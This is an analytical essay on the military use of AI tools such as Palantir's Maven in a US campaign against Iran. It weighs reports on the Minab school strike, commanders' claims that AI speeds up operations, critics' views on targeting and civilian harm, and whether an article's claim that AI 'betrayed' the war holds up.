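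Claude's part in this strike is unknown, and CBS could not verify whether anyone used it. Bloomberg's officials blame reliance on "the artificial intelligence embedded in Maven" without saying which component. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and attributed it to human error. In September, others described an overreliance on AI. Both accounts can be true, because the false record came from people, and relying on Maven could have kept them from catching it. The September officials also had months more evidence. All of these officials are anonymous, however, and any of them may prefer to blame another department.

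A staff without Maven would have worked from the same database and might also have struck the school, unless someone had used the extra hours of planning to look at a recent photograph. A language model could have helped if it had been able to compare the analyst's note with the target record. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

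The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and had not published it by 26 November, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for its release. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, contrary to the first line of ARY News's report, and Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame.

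In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second attack the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. It concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

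### What the commanders claim

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, reports Cooper's claim that the US achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. In a statement of 11 March, covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said that AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. He did not identify the processes, so outsiders cannot check whether the slow step was a search, a calculation or a person thinking.

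Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, made a more specific claim. He said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat information to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, and less than 700 metres in three seconds, so a pilot could learn about a missile battery before reaching it rather than long after. Air Force Times (2026) quotes Conley as saying that data indicate the tool "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He seems not to have released the data, and his remarks don't establish that the tool contained a language model. This is still the most persuasive of the military's claims, because it is easy to see how a faster warning would save a crew.

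Whether Cooper's claim about objectives holds depends on which objectives are meant. A campaign can degrade Iran's forces without stopping them. Trump's own goals were more ambitious, ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026). Turse (2026) argues in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the US achieved none of the stated goals. Whatever the software did, the near-closure of the strait in November is hard to reconcile with a decisive victory.

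### What the critics claim

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. The White House presented the campaign in those terms in April, counting more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. None of these counts is a measure of effectiveness. For this war, one such measure might be the number of tankers that pass through the strait each day.

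Publishing a count doesn't prove that commanders planned by it, however, and Cooper's advice in July suggests that he did not plan by it or equate hitting targets with success. Güngör (2026), in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*, relays a report by the news site Axios that Cooper told the White House the designated targets were "mostly exhausted". He thought further strikes would serve no strategic purpose without a major escalation.

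O'Connor takes the exhausted target list to cover all of Iran, while Güngör takes it to cover the two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. NV's *Командующий войсками США на Ближнем Востоке считает, что бить по району Ормузского*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Axios report, adds that American forces had never hit 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury. If the 13,000 were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 remained. The US had run short of targets that Cooper thought worth hitting in a limited campaign, and finding more of them faster would not have solved that.

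Larry Lewis founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses and advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. What officials told Bloomberg about Minab closely fits this description. Lewis also says that armed forces rarely get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Palantir's new check supports this point, since the company built it within months once there was a reason to want it.

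His main recommendation is to assess the effects of operations afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools help or do harm. Maven reportedly assesses strikes, but Minab would count as a success if the assessment only confirmed that the building had collapsed. Someone also has to establish what the building was. Until that is done for a decent sample of the 13,000 targets, neither the Pentagon nor its critics can say whether Maven raised or lowered the rate of mistakes.

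### Was the war "betrayed by AI"?

O'Connor's evidence mostly does not support his article's headline, which implies that AI failed at something the US relied on it to do and that the war went badly as a result. He writes that the machine is not entirely to blame, and reports former officials as saying that the systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. Feldstein blames leaders for expecting strikes to produce victory. Lewis says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

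The Minab attack comes closer to supporting the headline, because people apparently trusted Maven to catch an error that it missed. But the attack happened on the first day of the war, and O'Connor does not argue that it explains why Iran kept fighting or how Iran kept the strait nearly closed.

An incident involving a Chinese cargo ship best supports the headline. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, CNN reported in September that AI-produced intelligence had led the US to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US discovered the mistake only after its forces had moved to compel an inspection, and one source said the episode nearly started a war. If the report is right, AI misled its users about something important, but this would not explain the outcome in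 Iran, because the US discovered the mistake in time.

A stronger version of the headline's claim would be that fast targeting made leaders overconfident, so they started a war they would otherwise have avoided, or expected it to end in weeks. Feldstein's remark that leaders "have been surprised" hints at this. The claim is plausible, but governments expected short wars long before they had AI. To support it, O'Connor would need a record from before 28 February of someone with influence over the decision citing Maven's speed as a reason to expect a quick victory, and his article does not offer one.
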